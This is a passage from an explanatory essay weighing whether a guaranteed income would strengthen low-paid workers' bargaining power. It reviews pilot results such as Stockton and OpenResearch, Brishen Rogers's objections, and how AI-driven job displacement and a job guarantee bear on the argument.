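Warren replied that U+BI would be "a grand bargain with white America", in which everyone gained and Black Americans gained slightly more. Wealthy people would not gain, because they would pay more in new taxes than they received. The claim is plausible for a white worker on a low wage. If the government divided the same money equally, each adult would get $1,025 a month, so the supplement would cost that worker $25 a month. He would still be up to $1,000 a month better off than with no program, depending on his taxes. He might not see it that way, and Warren had no polling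 on the question.

Warren had two further reasons to think the supplement could help politically. Black Americans have long supported economic redistribution more than other Americans have, and he thought U+BI could bring people demanding reparations into the campaign for a basic income. Rogers (2017) understood him to mean that U+BI could be the centerpiece of a multiracial movement. Warren also thought the supplement would give progressives a stronger opening position in negotiations. If they had to give it up, they could settle for equal payments, which he expected would still help Black Americans disproportionately.

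## Would a guaranteed income strengthen low-paid workers, even if AI took their jobs?

Warren hopes that a guaranteed income would raise wages as well as relieve poverty. He thinks it could raise wages by increasing workers' bargaining power, because people who can afford to refuse a job can hold out for a better one.

### How cash could raise wages

Suppose everyone receives $1,000 a month. Warren told Simpson in 2018 that this would cover basic necessities, so nobody would have to rely on "a crappy job" to survive. A cleaner whose boss keeps changing her shifts could quit without going hungry. If only she quit, the company would hire someone else, but if thousands or millions of people refused jobs like hers, employers would have to offer more to fill them.

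Workers who can get by for a while without wages can afford to strike. Warren therefore called a guaranteed income "a universal strike fund", after the money unions save to support members on strike.

He presented all this as a hypothesis that he hoped Stockton's trial would help test, and said "I could be wrong". The only evidence he offered was "some hints" from Scandinavia, where governments support people generously between jobs. Those hints are hard to interpret because Denmark, for example, also has powerful unions that set high minimum standards.

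Warren sounded surer five years later, at a March 2023 panel transcribed in Aspen Institute's *The Promise of Guaranteed Income* (2023). He said that cash gives workers the leverage to turn down a bad job, leave for a better one or ask for a raise without fear. "What we're learning", he said, is that it "pushes up wages". He added that wages could also rise as people spend the money, because businesses would need more staff to serve them and would compete for workers.

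This second effect depends on where the money comes from. The government borrowed heavily for the pandemic payments Warren gave as his example, so they added a lot of spending to the economy. A permanent income funded through taxes, as Warren proposes, would mostly move spending from richer people to poorer ones. Poorer people spend more of what they get, so demand might still rise, but by much less.

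### What the trials found

Supporters cite the Stockton trial most often. According to SEED, the organization that ran it, the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28 to 40 percent in the first year, while the share in the control group, which got no payments, rose from 32 to 37 percent. On the Aspen panel, Natalie Foster said that recipients had found full-time work at "double the rate" of the control group. The recipients' share did rise by more than twice as much, but after a year it was only three percentage points higher than the control group's.

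The published results are weaker still. West and Castro (2023), in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, found no statistically significant effect on employment during the two years of $500 payments or six months after they ended. They counted stay-at-home parents and caregivers as employed. Their one-year comparison covered only 46 recipients and 65 people in the control group, because many had stopped answering surveys and the researchers left out students and retired or disabled people. With so few people, they could have missed quite a large effect in either direction.

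Their interviews do contain an example of what Warren had in mind. A recipient they call Brendan said he was "just not going to put myself through minimum wage work again". But we can't tell from his refusal whether any employer raised its pay.

A much larger trial, which Sam Altman had advertised in 2016, tested the amount Warren had suggested. The research group OpenResearch ran it in Illinois and Texas from 2020 to 2023, giving 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2025) reports that the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labor market by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower than the control group's.

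A drop in work like this is partly a good sign for Warren's hypothesis, though critics treat it as a drawback, because employers have no reason to raise pay unless some people stop taking their jobs. The recipients seem to have been under less pressure to take the first job they could get. A spell without work lasted 7.8 months on average in the control group, and the payments lengthened it by 0.8 months.

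But the extra time didn't lead to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement in job quality. They also ruled out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents. These findings are the strongest evidence against the individual half of Warren's argument, that a worker with $1,000 a month can hold out for a better job.

Two results from 2026 don't change the overall findings much. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) covers a California trial that paid 150 people $1,000 a month for two years. The evaluators found no significant change in whether people worked or how many hours they worked, but recipients were more likely than the control group to work part time and less likely to work full time. Some may have used the money to get a schedule that suited them. At the end of the two years, recipients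 worked 2.4 fewer hours a week than the control group. That is more than the drop in the OpenResearch trial, but the Alameda trial was too small to distinguish it from chance.

Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 122 American pilots for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Across the 30 randomized trials that published employment results, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four largest, which include OpenResearch's, the payments lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight, because half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer, and in the typical trial researchers lost track of more than a third of the participants.

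### Why pilots can't test the effect on wages

None of these trials could have shown whether a guaranteed income would raise wages in general. In Stockton, 125 of more than 300,000 residents received the money. A supermarket there probably employed no more than one or two recipients, and if they quit, it could replace them at the same wage. Even OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients were spread across 19 counties, including the areas around Chicago and Dallas.

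A bigger pilot in one town would run into a different problem. Suppose half the town's low-paid workers received $1,000 a month, and enough of them refused bad jobs that every employer had to raise pay by a dollar an hour. The half in the control group would get the raise too, so researchers comparing the two groups would find no difference in wages and might conclude that the payments had no effect on pay. To detect the effect, they would have to compare towns with payments to towns without them, and keep the payments going long enough for employers to adjust.

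Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that in standard models of how people search for jobs, a basic income could shift the gains from employment towards workers or towards employers. Employers might gain because someone receiving $1,000 a month might accept a convenient job near home at a wage they could not otherwise live on.

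Alaska's yearly dividend avoids the problem of scale, because nearly all residents receive it. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study that found the dividend had no effect on how much people work and another that found a modest reduction. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, too little to let many people quit.

The pandemic payments were larger and reached most of the country. At an October 2021 roundtable, Warren asked the labor economist Heidi Shierholz about workers' bargaining power. According to *Meeting Recap* (2021), she saw clear signs that it had grown, especially in restaurants and hotels, where people were leaving for better jobs. She also said that a universal income lets workers be more selective, but warned that the recent gains probably wouldn't last without policy changes. These departures are the closest thing to the mass refusal Warren had imagined. But restaurants were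 also reopening and hiring, and many workers were afraid of infection or had no child care, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the payments.

### Brishen Rogers's objection

Rogers thought cash was the wrong place to start. In his reply to Warren and other contributors (Boston Review, 2017), he argued that a basic income can't substitute for social insurance. Millions of Americans lack health care, housing or child care, and he thought introducing a basic income without fixing this might do more harm than good. His point also weakens the bargaining argument, because a worker whose family gets its health insurance through her job can't easily walk out, even with $1,000 a month.

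A guaranteed income also can't replace labor law. Rogers blamed much insecure work on legislatures and courts, which had limited both employers' duties and unions' powers to strike. Warren had described part of this problem when he told Simpson that American employers can permanently replace strikers. A guaranteed income could therefore help strikers buy food, but they might still lose their jobs.

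Rogers also doubted that organizing around basic income was the best strategy. He thought a movement of poor and middle-class people was more likely to win better health care, child care and wage laws first. It could then fight for a new system of collective bargaining, a public job guarantee and cash for parents, and only later for a generous basic income. He found an alliance between poor people and technology billionaires much less plausible.

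Warren and Rogers agree on a great deal. Rogers wrote that he shared Warren's belief in an unconditional right to be free from basic economic insecurity, and that policies that ignore race won't bring racial justice. Both want stronger unions and a job guarantee. Rogers listed universal child credits among the steps worth taking now, and on the Aspen panel Warren urged people to campaign for a larger Child Tax Credit.

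By then Warren had also accepted much of Rogers's argument. He said that a UBI that replaced other safety-net programs would undermine workers' power, and that winning a guaranteed income would require organized labor. His position is therefore somewhat circular, since winning the income would take the same worker power he wants it to build. A small payment could help if it gave people enough security to organize for a larger one. Still, Rogers's order seems safer, because a new labor law would help strikers even if Congress never passed a guaranteed income.

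### When employers no longer need the workers

Warren's hypothesis holds only while employers need the people who refuse work. AI could reduce that need without replacing every worker, because employers will pay a person only so much for a job a machine can do.

Suppose a call-center worker would accept $13 an hour with no other income but would hold out for $16 with a guaranteed income. Her work is worth $20 an hour to the company. If only people can do the work, the guaranteed income helps her, because her wage will now be at least $16. But if an AI system can do it for $15 an hour, the company won't pay her more than that. She might have kept the job at $14 without the guaranteed income, but now she must lower her demand or leave. She may prefer to leave, but she can't force her wage up. If the system costs only $5 an hour, she will lose the job with or without the guaranteed income.

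Rogers had warned against a careless version of this reasoning. He wrote that if people believe automation is workers' greatest problem, labor standards and organizing will seem futile, because higher wages will only speed up automation. He called this a false choice and wanted people who care about inequality to help steer technology. He is right about jobs that machines do badly or expensively, where workers can still push for more. The example applies to jobs where a machine already costs only slightly more than a worker.

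Care work may be the most important exception. Foster told the Aspen panel that it was not at risk of any automation. That is too confident, but many families will probably still want a person to look after a baby or a dying parent. Care workers could still lose bargaining power if people who lost office jobs started applying for care jobs. A guaranteed income would help a little, because some of those people could afford to wait or retrain.

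So far, the evidence suggests that AI has affected hiring more than total employment. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but could not detect a fall in total employment.

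If AI is the reason young applicants aren't getting job offers, they are the first to lose the power that Warren describes, since they have no offers to refuse. Employers still need most of the people who already have jobs, so a guaranteed income could still help those workers bargain.

### Comparing $12,000 with a low wage

Warren's guaranteed income of $12,000 a year is 38 percent of the $31,200 that a full-time worker earns at $15 an hour. Whether that is enough depends on whether the worker is on strike or has lost the job for good.

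A worker who spends $2,000 a month and has $3,000 in savings could stay on strike for six weeks before her savings ran out. With a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month, she could last three months, which might be long enough to win. But if she had already built the payment into her budget, for example by moving to a better apartment, and now spent $3,000 a month, her savings would again last only six weeks.

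The trials found evidence of both spending and saving. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients used nearly all the money each month, either by spending more or by working less. In Alameda, 35 percent of recipients had more than $500 in savings after two years, compared with 12 percent of the control group. Workers can't use up a union's strike fund before a strike, because it pays out only during one. It also gives nothing to people who cross the picket line, whereas a guaranteed income would pay them too.

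The payment is far too small to replace lost wages. A worker who had been receiving both wages and the payment would see her income fall from $43,200 to $12,000, or by 72 percent, if she lost her job. Unemployment insurance might help for some months, but after that she would have to find other work, rely on relatives or live in poverty. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) also notes that basic income experiments usually pay at most about $1,000 a month, which "is not enough to replace work".

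Raising the payment to $31,200, to match the $15 wage, would cost about $8 trillion a year, roughly what the federal government now spends on everything. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, proposed a smaller payment of $1,000 a month for every adult. Sperling estimates in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* that Yang's plan would cost more than $3 trillion a year.

### Cash, jobs or both?

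Some people expect AI to create enough wealth to cover the cost of a guaranteed income. The New Republic quotes Elon Musk's prediction of a "universal high income" and reports that a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, expects "radical abundance" to pay for a basic income. Such wealth might make a large payment affordable if the owners of the technology shared the money. Michael Tubbs, who started the Stockton trial as the city's mayor, wants everyone to have an ownership stake in AI because everyone's data helped build it.

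The case for a smaller payment relies less on forecasts. On the Aspen panel, Foster asked the investor Roy Bahat, rather than Warren, about generative AI. Bahat said that five years earlier people had worried about truck drivers, and now they worried about illustrators and accountants. Since nobody could predict who would be next, he wanted a stable floor for everyone. However, $1,000 a month would replace only a small part of an accountant's salary.

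Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, would rather spend the gains from AI on jobs. He objects that a UBI gives the same amount to people who need it and people who don't, and that it ignores how much useful work goes undone for lack of money. He proposes millions of publicly funded jobs in child care, elder care, teaching and support for people with disabilities. In one example, the government pays for or subsidizes 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, which would cost up to $1.5 trillion, or about half as much as Yang's plan. Alondra Nelson, who helped draft the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told The New Republic that cash can't replace the community and identity people get from work.

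Warren wants both a job guarantee and a guaranteed income, though he admitted to Simpson that supporters lacked the political power to win either. A guaranteed job at $15 an hour would fully replace a low wage. It would also put pressure on private employers, since few people would stay in a $12 job if they could get a public one at $15. A guaranteed income would reach people who are too ill to work or are caring for a parent full time, for whom a guaranteed job would do little. It would also reach people who might not suit the guaranteed jobs, such as an accountant who would make a poor nursing assistant.

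If AI did take a large share of private jobs, the job guarantee would also preserve more of workers' bargaining power than a guaranteed income would. Public care workers could strike, and families would notice the same day. People who lived only on a monthly payment would have no work to withhold, so they would have to rely on their votes if Congress decided to cut the payment.
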